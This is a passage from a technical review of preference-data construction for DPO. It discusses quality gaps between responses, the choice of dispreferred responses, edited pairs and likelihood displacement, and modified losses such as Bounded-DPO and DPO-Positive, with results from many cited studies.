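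Their results on selection are more useful for planning a budget. They started with 16,500 pairs, in which a 32B model's response was preferred to a 3B model's, and chose the 5,000 with the widest gap on each quality. Training on any of these subsets gave a score within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard maths problems. Selecting by step coherence was the most consistent choice, although it often picked the same pairs as selecting by the quality of the overall plan. They compared the subsets with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so the subsets may have done well because 5,000 pairs were enough, not because the gaps were wide.

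### Near ties and very wide gaps

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and tested whether a gap can be too wide. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team built datasets with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Gaps of 2 or 3 gave the best results, beating the narrower gaps by 1.29 points on average and the wider ones by 5.42.

Wide gaps surprisingly hurt performance, whereas in the Qwen experiments it only levelled off. He and colleagues suggest that obvious contrasts make the task too easy, but the prompts in the wide-gap group may be a better explanation. Although the team balanced the number of pairs in each group, wide gaps tend to come from prompts that some models answer well and others badly. In a separate test, they found that prompts whose responses varied widely in score made worse training data.

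The size of the gap also mattered less than the quality of the preferred response when the team added one improvement at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Choosing moderate gaps raised the average score by 0.45 points, and then choosing higher-scoring responses raised it by another 1.36.

Even a clear gap can fail if the preferred and dispreferred responses always come from different sources. When other models wrote all the preferred responses and the model in training wrote all the dispreferred ones, its average over three benchmarks fell from 16.9 to 15.9. Mixing sources on both sides raised it to 29.4. In their Tülu 3 experiments, Geng and colleagues also had one model write all the preferred responses and another write all the dispreferred ones, without this failure, but neither was the model in training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer answers from a smaller model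 in the same family to its own, its average fell only slightly.

Near ties cause trouble for a different reason. Annotators often disagree about them, and the two responses differ too little for the model to tell them apart easily. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the gap in its original ratings and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the gap narrowed.

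The preferred response in a near tie may still be a good answer, so MixDPO uses it for SFT. The method first applies DPO to the pairs with clear gaps, starting with the widest, and then SFT to the preferred responses from the rest. When SFT was used only for pairs with gaps below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset, the model scored 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored lower than ordinary DPO, 16.6 against 20.4.

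The method is also sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 6.5. Raising it to 1.5 moved half the dataset to SFT and lowered the score to 3.8, almost the same as before preference training. Pang and colleagues make a reasonable case for keeping some near ties as demonstrations, but their results don't support using SFT for every pair with a modest gap.

### Why do the studies disagree about quality?

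Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses helped much more than a wider gap, whereas in the Qwen experiments the quality of the preferred responses stopped mattering once they were about as good as the model's own. Both teams trained the same Tülu 3 checkpoint with DPO, so neither the checkpoint nor the training method can explain the difference.

The findings on gap width may not conflict. The narrowest average gap in Pan and colleagues' comparison was 1.34 points on their reward model's scale, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better response a 79% chance of being preferred. GPT-4o preferred Qwen 3B's answer to Qwen 1.5B's about as often, and that pairing was already past the point where wider gaps stopped helping. The conversion is rough because the scorers differ, but it suggests that all of Pan and colleagues' datasets had wide enough gaps and that widening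 them further would achieve little.

The results on preferred quality are harder to reconcile. One possible explanation is that many of Pan and colleagues' preferred responses were worse than the model's own, since much of UltraFeedback came from older, weaker models. In the Qwen experiments, quality also mattered when preferred responses were worse than the model's own. Even in the "best" tier, a quarter of the responses scored no higher than the average medium-tier response. Moving up a tier could therefore have replaced many responses the model could already beat. The team didn't report how the reward model scored the starting model's typical answers, so we can't tell how many.

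The choice of benchmarks also explains part of the difference. The advantage of better preferred responses was largest on AlpacaEval 2. On the other four benchmarks, raising the preferred responses from low to best added 2.9 points on average, and lowering the dispreferred ones from high to worst added 2.2. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, so a 10-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 alone would raise their average by less than one point. Conversational performance could therefore have kept improving after their average levelled off.

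Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen 3B pairs scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best preferred responses and worst dispreferred ones. But the Qwen dataset had more than six times as many prompts, and the two teams generated their test answers differently.

The scorer is a less likely explanation, because He and colleagues, who used a language model's ratings instead of a reward model, also found a large benefit from better preferred responses. With the same mix of gaps, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 out of 9 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average. As in Pan and colleagues' comparison, the dispreferred responses in the higher-scoring pairs were also better. The scorer did make some difference. In a direct test, using the language model's scores produced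 a model 1.4 points better than using scores from Pan and colleagues' reward model.

The Qwen team varied quality by changing the model that wrote all the preferred responses, while the other two teams chose each response by its own score. Choosing by score should help most on tests where a language model is the judge, since the scorer and judge reward similar features. A larger model's typical answer may have fewer of those features. This would explain why He and colleagues agree with Pan and colleagues, since four of their six benchmarks use a language model to judge conversation.

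Human editing, like selection by score, changes the gap one pair at a time. Unlike in any of the experiments here, the edited response keeps much of the original's wording. Geng and colleagues suggest that light human edits of weak responses could be a cheap way to create useful gaps, but they didn't try it. A direct test would have annotators edit responses to just below, at and well above the model's usual standard while keeping the gap the same.

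## Which dispreferred responses are worth training against?

An annotator rarely needs to write a dispreferred response, because usable ones cost almost nothing. If the annotator has corrected a draft, the uncorrected version can serve as the dispreferred response. Otherwise, the developer can sample another answer from the model or have a much smaller model write one. Paying someone to rewrite a dispreferred response is worthwhile only if the rewrite trains the model better than these alternatives, and by enough to justify the wage.

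Making a dispreferred response worse probably won't make it more useful to train against. Doing so added little in Pan and colleagues' experiments, and widening the quality gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses stops helping beyond a moderate size. Who wrote the dispreferred response and what kind of mistake it contains can matter more.

### Smaller models' failures

Developers often use the model's own wrong answers as dispreferred responses, reasonably assuming that a model should learn from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption in their programming experiments, which varied only the dispreferred responses. They trained each Qwen2.5 model with SFT on 75,752 problems and then with DPO on another 24,248, where every dispreferred response failed at least one test.

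The table gives the percentage of 5,000 new problems solved, averaged over four sampled answers to each.

| Model trained | Further SFT only | Own failures, from after SFT | Own failures, from before SFT | Smaller Qwen models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

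In all 18 combinations of a model and a smaller source, training against the smaller model's failures beat training against either version of the model's own failures. It also beat further SFT, so the models learned something from the smaller models' failures that they did not learn from the preferred responses alone. The smaller source didn't have to come from the same family. The 14B model got its best result, 63.3%, with failures from a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

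The advantage is smaller on some other measures. When the 72B model gave only its most likely answer instead of sampling, it solved 68.3% of problems after training on its original version's failures and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on smaller models' failures. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it scored 91.8% with its own failures and 91.5% to 92.7% with those of smaller Qwen models.

The 14B results suggest why sampling matters. Training against failures the model produced after SFT lowered the success rate of sampled answers from 60.2% to 58.2%, but raised the success rate of the most likely answer from 61.7% to 63.3%. The model seems to have become more erratic without becoming less capable, possibly because making its typical answers less likely spread probability over many unusual ones.

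Cai and colleagues also mixed failures from two sources. The 14B model solved 59.73% of problems when all the dispreferred responses came from its original version. Replacing a quarter of them with the small Llama model's failures raised this to 61.58%, and replacing all of them raised it to 63.28%. Just over half of the gain came from replacing the first quarter, so a team that already has its own model's failures may not need to replace them all.

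Small models also need little compute. Generating eight candidate answers to each of the 24,248 problems took 0.64 hours with the 3B model on an H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 2.37 hours with the 14B model. A person who spent one minute adding an error to one answer per problem would need about 400 hours.

### How much depends on the particular mistake?

If a dispreferred response helps because it contains an instructive mistake, it should stop helping when it no longer matches the prompt. Cai and colleagues tested this by pairing the small models' failed programs with different problems. They renamed the main function to suit the new problem and checked that the program still failed. In a further test, they also shuffled the words and symbols of these programs, which left no working code.

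| Model trained | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Failures from other problems | Failures from the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Even failing code shuffled between problems did better than gibberish of the same length. Matching each failure to its own problem added 1.2 points for the 72B model, 0.7 for the 14B, 0.3 for the 32B and nothing for the 7B. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but much of the benefit clearly doesn't require a mistake specific to the prompt. An annotator who carefully plants such a mistake could gain only the rest, although that gain might be larger with well-chosen mistakes than with a small model's accidental ones.

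The likelihood of the dispreferred response also affected the success rate. For each problem, the team took eight failed answers from one source and measured how probable each was under the reference model. They then trained the 14B model against the less likely answers, random ones, or the more likely ones. The three answers chosen for each problem had to pass the same fraction of tests and have similar lengths. With answers from the 1.5B model, the success rate was 63.14% for less likely answers, 62.39% for random ones and 61.88% for more likely ones. Less likely answers beat more likely ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

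Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, though. The 14B model's own less likely failures were about as improbable, per token, as the 3B model's randomly chosen ones, but training on the 14B model's failures gave 59.9% and training on the 3B model's gave 62.9%. Something else about a model's own failures makes them poor training material, and the experiments don't identify it.

### Why a near miss can teach little

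Cai and colleagues explain their results by treating each response as a set of features. DPO pushes the model along the features in which the two responses differ, and a feature that they share cancels out. Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list:

- the correct program returns `max(xs)`;
- a plainly wrong program returns `min(xs)`;
- a near miss returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative.

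Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. For the list −3 and −1, the correct program returns −1, a plainly wrong one returns −3, and a near miss that includes an unnecessary zero in the comparison returns 0. Pairing the correct program with the plainly wrong one pushes the model towards choosing the maximum. Pairing it with the near miss only discourages the unnecessary zero, because both programs choose the maximum. If the model still needs to learn to choose the maximum, even a neutral piece of text would be a better dispreferred response than the near miss, because that pair would still push the model to do so.

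The value of a source of dispreferred responses, compared with some baseline source, is then

$$\kappa = a\,(1 - 2c)$$

Here a is the total amount by which the source's responses move the first training step, measured along the direction that most improves the model. The adverse share c is the fraction of that movement that goes the wrong way. The net movement is half of a when c is a quarter, and zero when c is a half. The team proves that a positive κ leads to a better model if training is short enough and the features stay fixed. Nobody can observe a or c directly, so the theory is more useful for explaining the experiments than for predicting which source to use.

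The same example also shows when a near miss is worth having. If the model already chooses the maximum but often adds the zero, training against the near miss corrects that fault, while training against `min(xs)` teaches the model nothing. An annotator can't tell which case applies from the pair alone, because it depends on the mistakes the model makes.

### What the ideal distribution looks like

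The formula that Won and colleagues derived for the ideal dispreferred responses also depends on what the model already writes. A response should appear often on the dispreferred side if the reference model writes it often and the target model would write it less often. Won and colleagues say this resolves a disagreement between researchers who want the strongest possible contrast and those who want fine distinctions, because neither is a goal in itself. A mistake that the model would never make, whether glaring or subtle, barely appears in the ideal data, which is a good argument against inventing mistakes.

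In the earlier three-answer example, the formula changes the model's own distribution only slightly at realistic settings. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the ideal dispreferred responses would be 8% excellent, 59% ordinary and 33% bad, compared with 10%, 60% and 30% for the reference model's own answers. A developer could roughly match that mix just by sampling from the model.

This seems to contradict the finding that a model's own failures make poor dispreferred responses, but the two results concern different situations. The formula describes DPO trained to its optimum, whereas Cai and colleagues made one pass through the data. They also kept only failures, while the ideal distribution includes some good answers. Won and colleagues confirmed their result only with synthetic data, so the coding experiments are the better guide for a team choosing between sources today.

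### Can the dispreferred response have too much influence?

Carefully rewriting dispreferred responses would be more valuable if they had most of the influence on training, as Cho and colleagues argue they do. DPO lowers its loss by increasing the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred response's. The preferred response's log-probability cannot rise above zero, which corresponds to certainty, but the dispreferred response's log-probability has no lower limit.

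Training can keep lowering the loss just by making the dispreferred response less likely. Training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small part of UltraFeedback made both the preferred and dispreferred responses less likely, with a larger drop for the dispreferred ones.

Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, changes the loss and leaves the data alone. It replaces the dispreferred response's probability with a mixture:

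$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability. Driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero therefore improves the ratio by at most a factor of two, and any further improvement has to come from raising the preferred response's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

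On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 against DPO's 25.3 with the 0.5B model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7B model. It also raised the smaller model's accuracy on school maths problems from 27.5% to 30.0%. These gains are modest and come from one run per setting, but they required no annotation.

The case for always preventing the preferred response from losing probability is less clear. Won and colleagues argue that the loss is part of how a model learns broad skills, such as following varied instructions, because learning them requires spreading probability over more kinds of answer. Their version of DPO, which raises the preferred response's probability without raising the dispreferred one's, did better than ordinary DPO on factual questions. On Arena-Hard, it scored 24.0 with one dataset, compared with 25.4 to 30.0 for DPO depending on β, and fell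 within DPO's range with another dataset. A team that wants factual accuracy therefore has more reason to limit the dispreferred response's influence than one that wants better conversational ability.

### The lowest-scoring sample is a poor choice

Teams that sample many answers usually pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this stops working as the number of samples grows. They sampled up to 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from four Llama and Mistral models, scored them with a reward model, and trained each model with DPO. More samples brought no steady improvement on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

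To find out why, they selected seven answers to each prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They paired these in every possible way to make 21 datasets, then trained four starting models on each, producing 84 trained models. The best dispreferred response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean. Trained on pairs of that response and the one two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2, about 3 points higher than when trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

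Choosing a dispreferred response that was too good was much worse. With the same preferred response and a dispreferred one that was one standard deviation above the mean, the score was 34.6.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers led to overfitting. It produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests that the two answers in each pair were too easy to tell apart. Rarity may also be part of the problem, since a model writes its worst answer in 200 only about once in 200 attempts. Learning to avoid that answer therefore prevents few of the mistakes users normally see.

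Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to pair the best answer from the whole pool with the worst of just five random ones. With 400 samples per prompt, this scored 49.1, while using the worst of all 400 scored 42.0. Both datasets used the same preferred responses, so the 7-point difference came from the dispreferred responses alone. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, it is only about 1.2 below on average, so the rule probably works by avoiding extremes rather than by finding an exact point.

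Pan and colleagues' "worst" responses were also the worst of about five, which may be why they saw no harm from using them. An annotator told to make a response as bad as possible could easily produce something worse.

### Wrong for one prompt, right for another

Some dispreferred responses contain nothing bad. If a user asks for two bullet points and the model writes three good ones, the response should be dispreferred, but it would be right for a user who had asked for three. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this a boundary failure in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* and argue that a model that sees such responses only on the dispreferred side may learn to avoid them everywhere.

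One team sampled answers from a 4B Qwen model and had the model correct those that met some of a prompt's requirements but not all. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs, each with the correction preferred over the original answer. For 282 of the failed answers, Gemini also wrote a new prompt that the answer satisfied, and the team added a second pair under that prompt with the original answer preferred over the correction.

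The team tested whether the trained models ranked responses correctly under 146 new prompts of this kind. The model trained with ordinary DPO was correct 6.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Training on the reversed pairs raised this to 62.3% without harming ranking under the original prompts. That model's average margin under the new prompts was still close to zero, so it had mostly unlearned a bias rather than learned a firm preference.

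Repeating 282 of the ordinary pairs instead left the figure at 6.8%, which rules out the extra data as the cause. Mechanically altering the original prompt's requirements, rather than writing a new prompt to fit the answer, raised it only to 32.9%.

Ordinary DPO also had side effects. It lowered instruction-following in the third turn of multilingual conversations from 69.5 to 66.1, while the version with reversed pairs scored 70.5. It also increased the average answer length on one benchmark from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 for the version with reversed pairs. Training that penalized missing requirements may have taught the model to cover everything.

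For such failures, writing a new prompt may be a better use of an annotator's time than rewriting the response. In a blind check of 200 examples, people agreed with the reversed label 99% of the time, so a language model can probably do most of this work. Wang and colleagues excluded factual errors, unsafe content and incoherent answers, because no honest prompt would make them good responses. For the same reason, a false statement is a safer error to plant than a format or tone that another user might want.

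### Planting errors on purpose

Deliberate errors are most promising when they copy mistakes the model makes. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied how Qwen2-7B failed at maths and found that about 75% of its errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term, rather than a bad plan.

They then had each model introduce errors into its own correct solutions. For each step, they prompted the model to replace, swap or delete something, which changed about ten tokens. They discarded edits that altered too much and trained on the remaining pairs and ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Because the two solutions in each edited pair were nearly identical, they applied DPO only to the edited step and added an SFT term whenever the correct solution lost probability.

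Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 85.4% to 88.4% on school maths problems and from 52.2% to 59.9% on the harder MATH benchmark. Step-DPO, an earlier method that used GPT-4 to annotate errors, scored 88.5% and 55.8% with a model of the same size. Models with around 70 billion parameters gained only about one point on most tests.

The planted errors, the ordinary pairs and the SFT term all contributed to this improvement. In tests that changed parts of the method, Qwen2-7B still scored between 58.1% and 59.4% on MATH, so none of the changes removed more than 1.8 points of the 7.7-point gain.

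These near misses may have worked because they matched the model's weaknesses, as with a program that already chooses the maximum but adds a zero. The results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fit this explanation. The 72B Qwen model solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training, which Xu and colleagues attribute to failures that had little to do with subtle mistakes.

Writing a convincing factual error is harder than changing a number. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce edits for training models that summarize clinical notes. In one direction, the GPT model made a good summary worse by adding false or unimportant details or removing important ones. In the other, it corrected a weak model's summary.

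A doctor and two medical students checked the edits on a sample of ten. They judged that only 54% of GPT-4's instructions for damaging a summary, and 33% of GPT-3.5's, would introduce a factual problem. Removing information usually did harm, but only 35% of GPT-4's additions did. They judged that only 43% of GPT-4's corrections would improve accuracy. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but training on a pair whose "error" is harmless teaches a model the wrong preference.

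DPO on these edits raised a measure of factual accuracy by 1.35% for Llama 2 7B and 2.93% for the much weaker GPT-2. In both this study and the maths one, language models inserted the errors, so neither shows how much an hour of human work on dispreferred responses would help, or whether it would be better to use free dispreferred responses and spend the money on improving preferred ones.

### When might it be worth paying a person?

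There is little reason to pay annotators to rewrite dispreferred responses for ordinary coding or conversation. Small models can generate failures at almost no cost. Teams can avoid extreme failures by sampling and scoring responses, and can change the loss to limit the damage from a poorly chosen one. If a team wants a specific error, a language model can usually insert it.

Failures sampled from a model are less useful when a mistake is rare, serious and hard to detect automatically. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous drug dose in one answer out of 200, and the team has 500 medical prompts. If the team sampled eight answers to each prompt, about 20 of the 4,000 answers would contain the error, and a specialist might have to read them all to find it. The specialist could instead plant a wrong dose in 500 good answers in a little over eight hours, at one minute each. The specialist would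 also know which wrong doses look plausible, whereas a small model's random errors might not be plausible.

A medical specialist does not have to write all the dispreferred responses. A language model could propose several wrong doses for each answer, and the specialist could reject the harmless or absurd ones. Coding teams can skip that check because software tests confirm that a program fails. In medicine, confirming that the dispreferred response is worse may be the part of the specialist's work most worth paying for.

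## What goes wrong when a pair is a response and its own edit?

When an annotator corrects a draft, the draft and the correction form a preference pair and share most of their words. This overlap leaves fewer accidental differences for the model to learn, but it can also lead DPO to lower the probability of the correction as well as the draft.

### Fewer accidental differences

Two independently written responses differ in many ways unrelated to why one was preferred. One may be longer, more formal or full of headings, and DPO can make those features more likely along with the better answer. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) built pairs in which Gemma 2 always wrote the preferred response and Mistral always wrote the dispreferred one. The preferred responses contained more emojis, and the trained models learned such features. An editor who corrects one fact leaves the tone and layout alone,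 so a model can't learn a preference about either from that pair.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), uses the GPT-4 Turbo revisions described earlier, so no person did the editing. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- CLAIR, in which GPT-4 Turbo's revision is preferred to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's original answer;
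- ranked Llama answers, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two answers from Llama;
- ranked answers from other models, taken from UltraFeedback;
- independent GPT-4 answers, in which a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo is preferred to Llama's.

They also introduced Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each response's probability should move. With r̂ again standing for β times a response's log-ratio, two of them are

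$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, which suits pairs whose preferred response is better than what the model usually writes. When the preferred response is worse than that, APO-down is a better fit because it lowers the likelihood of both responses, and lowers the dispreferred one further.

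The table shows the best gain, in points, among 18 training checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45 before training.

| Dataset | Distinct tokens in common | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Ranked Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Ranked answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
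| Independent GPT-4 answers | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain. Training on GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers made the model worse under all three losses, so having a stronger model write the preferred responses can't explain CLAIR's success. As the team had predicted, APO-down worked best on the answers from other models, most of which were weaker than Llama.

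With plain DPO, though, the revisions added only 0.55 points, far less than ranked pairs of Llama's own answers did. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first but later like APO-down, which is the wrong direction when the revisions are better than the model's own answers.

The advantage over ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The team picked the best checkpoint using the benchmark itself, and CLAIR's average gain across checkpoints was 2.93 points. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, the best gains were 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for ranked Llama answers. On AlpacaEval 2, ranked Llama answers did better, with a gain of 7.63 compared with 5.08 for CLAIR.

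The revisions weren't very light either. Turning one response into the other took an average of 1,108 character changes, compared with 1,258 for two separate Llama answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about pairs in which a person has corrected a single word.

### What DPO learns from one corrected word

Suppose a model writes "The answer is Sydney, the capital of Australia" and an annotator changes "Sydney" to "Canberra". Both sentences share the opening p ("The answer is") and the ending s (", the capital of Australia"). They differ only in the middle, where the preferred sentence has a ("Canberra") and the dispreferred one has b ("Sydney").

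A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the text before it. The bracket in the DPO gradient therefore splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) ={}& \big[\nabla \log \pi(p \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(p \mid x)\big] \\ &+ \big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x,p) - \nabla \log \pi(b \mid x,p)\big] \\ &+ \big[\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x,p,a) - \nabla \log \pi(s \mid x,p,b)\big]\end{aligned}$$

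The first part is zero because the opening follows the same text in both sentences, so its upward and downward pushes cancel. The opening also drops out of the weight in front of the bracket. The second part makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely, as the annotator intended.

The third part doesn't cancel, because the same ending follows different names. Suppose the model gives "capital" a probability of 90% after "Canberra, the" but only 60% after "Sydney, the", where it might have written "largest city". The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so training pushes "capital" up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.4 in the second. Because the contexts are so similar, both pushes act largely on the same parameters. The downward push is larger, so "capital" becomes less likely even after "Canberra".

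Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, for a simplified model and a one-token edit. They assume the shared ending is more probable after the correct token than after the incorrect one. To first order, the probabilities of the tokens before the edit don't change, the probability of the corrected token rises, and the probabilities of the tokens after it fall. The preferred response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

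In this simplified model, if the two names are equally likely at first, a small training step raises the log-probability of "Canberra" by 1 unit and lowers that of "capital" by 0.06. Seventeen such words would outweigh the gain. In a real answer, many later words would be about equally likely after either name, so their probabilities would barely change. The danger is therefore greatest when an early error affects much of what follows, as in a calculation.

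Real models also use the same parameters for the opening and everything else, so changes elsewhere can shift the opening's probability as a side effect. The DPO loss does not penalize this drift.

For any pair, Yuan and colleagues approximate the effect of one small step as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

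where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and C is a positive constant. If the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 9 and their product is 5, the preferred response changes by −C and the dispreferred one by −4C. The gap grows by 3C, so the loss falls although both responses have become less likely. Text that the responses share makes the gradients more alike and raises their product.

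In a test of the theory, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one gained probability. When both words were followed by "sentiment", the preferred response lost probability, and it lost more when "based on my judgement" was added after that. Where both responses lost probability, the measured gradients did not meet the formula's condition, so the theory predicts the direction of the change better than the exact threshold.

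### Where the lost probability goes

Likelihood displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

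Razin and colleagues' explanation is that "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model. Subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared meaning as refusals, and the remaining direction can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. Yuan and colleagues predict that a one-word preferred response gains probability, but their theory treats the model's representation of the prompt as fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let training change it.

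The same thing happened on a more realistic task. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from a model for each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the refusal was labelled as better in every pair that contained only one.

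An annotator who polishes the wording of a refusal would create this kind of pair. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, because DPO has worked well there. Displacement is more worrying in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes.

### Which edited pairs are risky?

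Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide. They developed a score based on hidden states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the text so far:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

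Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and dispreferred responses. The team took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the ranking by this score and trained a model on each group. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. When the team ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, this pattern did not appear, and the preferred responses gained probability in almost every group.

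UltraFeedback pairs usually come from different models, and even the closest ones may differ a lot, so this isn't a direct test of human edits. But the formula suggests why a small edit need not be the worst case. If the two responses are almost identical, the two terms nearly cancel and the score is close to zero. The score can be far higher when the dispreferred response is much longer, because H_l then sums more hidden states. Corrections that mostly delete text may therefore be riskier than those that replace a word.

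In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the data, but discarding this many pairs would waste most of the edits a team had paid for.

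Huang and Goyal approach the problem from the other side, by measuring how much improvement a pair offers for the amount of text that differs. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Δr is the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, Δe is the number of token changes between them, and Δp is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Two independent answers with a reward difference of 1, 400 token changes and a log-probability difference of 50 score 0.0005. A correction with a reward difference of 0.5, 20 token changes and a log-probability difference of 5 scores 0.0047, about nine times as much.

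Datasets with higher average DCRM produced larger gains on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. When Huang and Goyal chose pairs by DCRM instead of by the widest reward difference, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own responses improved from 22.8 to 24.8. A seven-billion-parameter model barely changed, probably because its responses were already similar.

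A light edit is valuable only if it fixes something important. Choosing the closest pairs without considering the reward difference raised the larger model's score only from 12.6 to 14.8, compared with 22.4 when the reward difference was also considered.

An edit that changes few words can also have a very different probability from the original draft. StepFun's perplexity figures imply that a 200-token post-edit would have a log-probability about 60 lower than a typical draft's, compared with an average difference of 32 between two of the larger Llama model's own answers. No one has tested DCRM on human edits, but it would let a team compare edited pairs with ranked pairs before training.

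### Protecting the preferred response

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As Yuan and colleagues present it, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] - \lambda \max\big(0, -h(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where h is the log-ratio and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take the earlier case in which the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the dispreferred one's by 5. With β at 0.1, DPO counts this as an improvement of 0.4. DPO-Positive subtracts λ, so the change no longer reduces the loss if λ is above 0.4. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summarization, the preferred summaries steadily gained probability under DPO-Positive and lost it under DPO.

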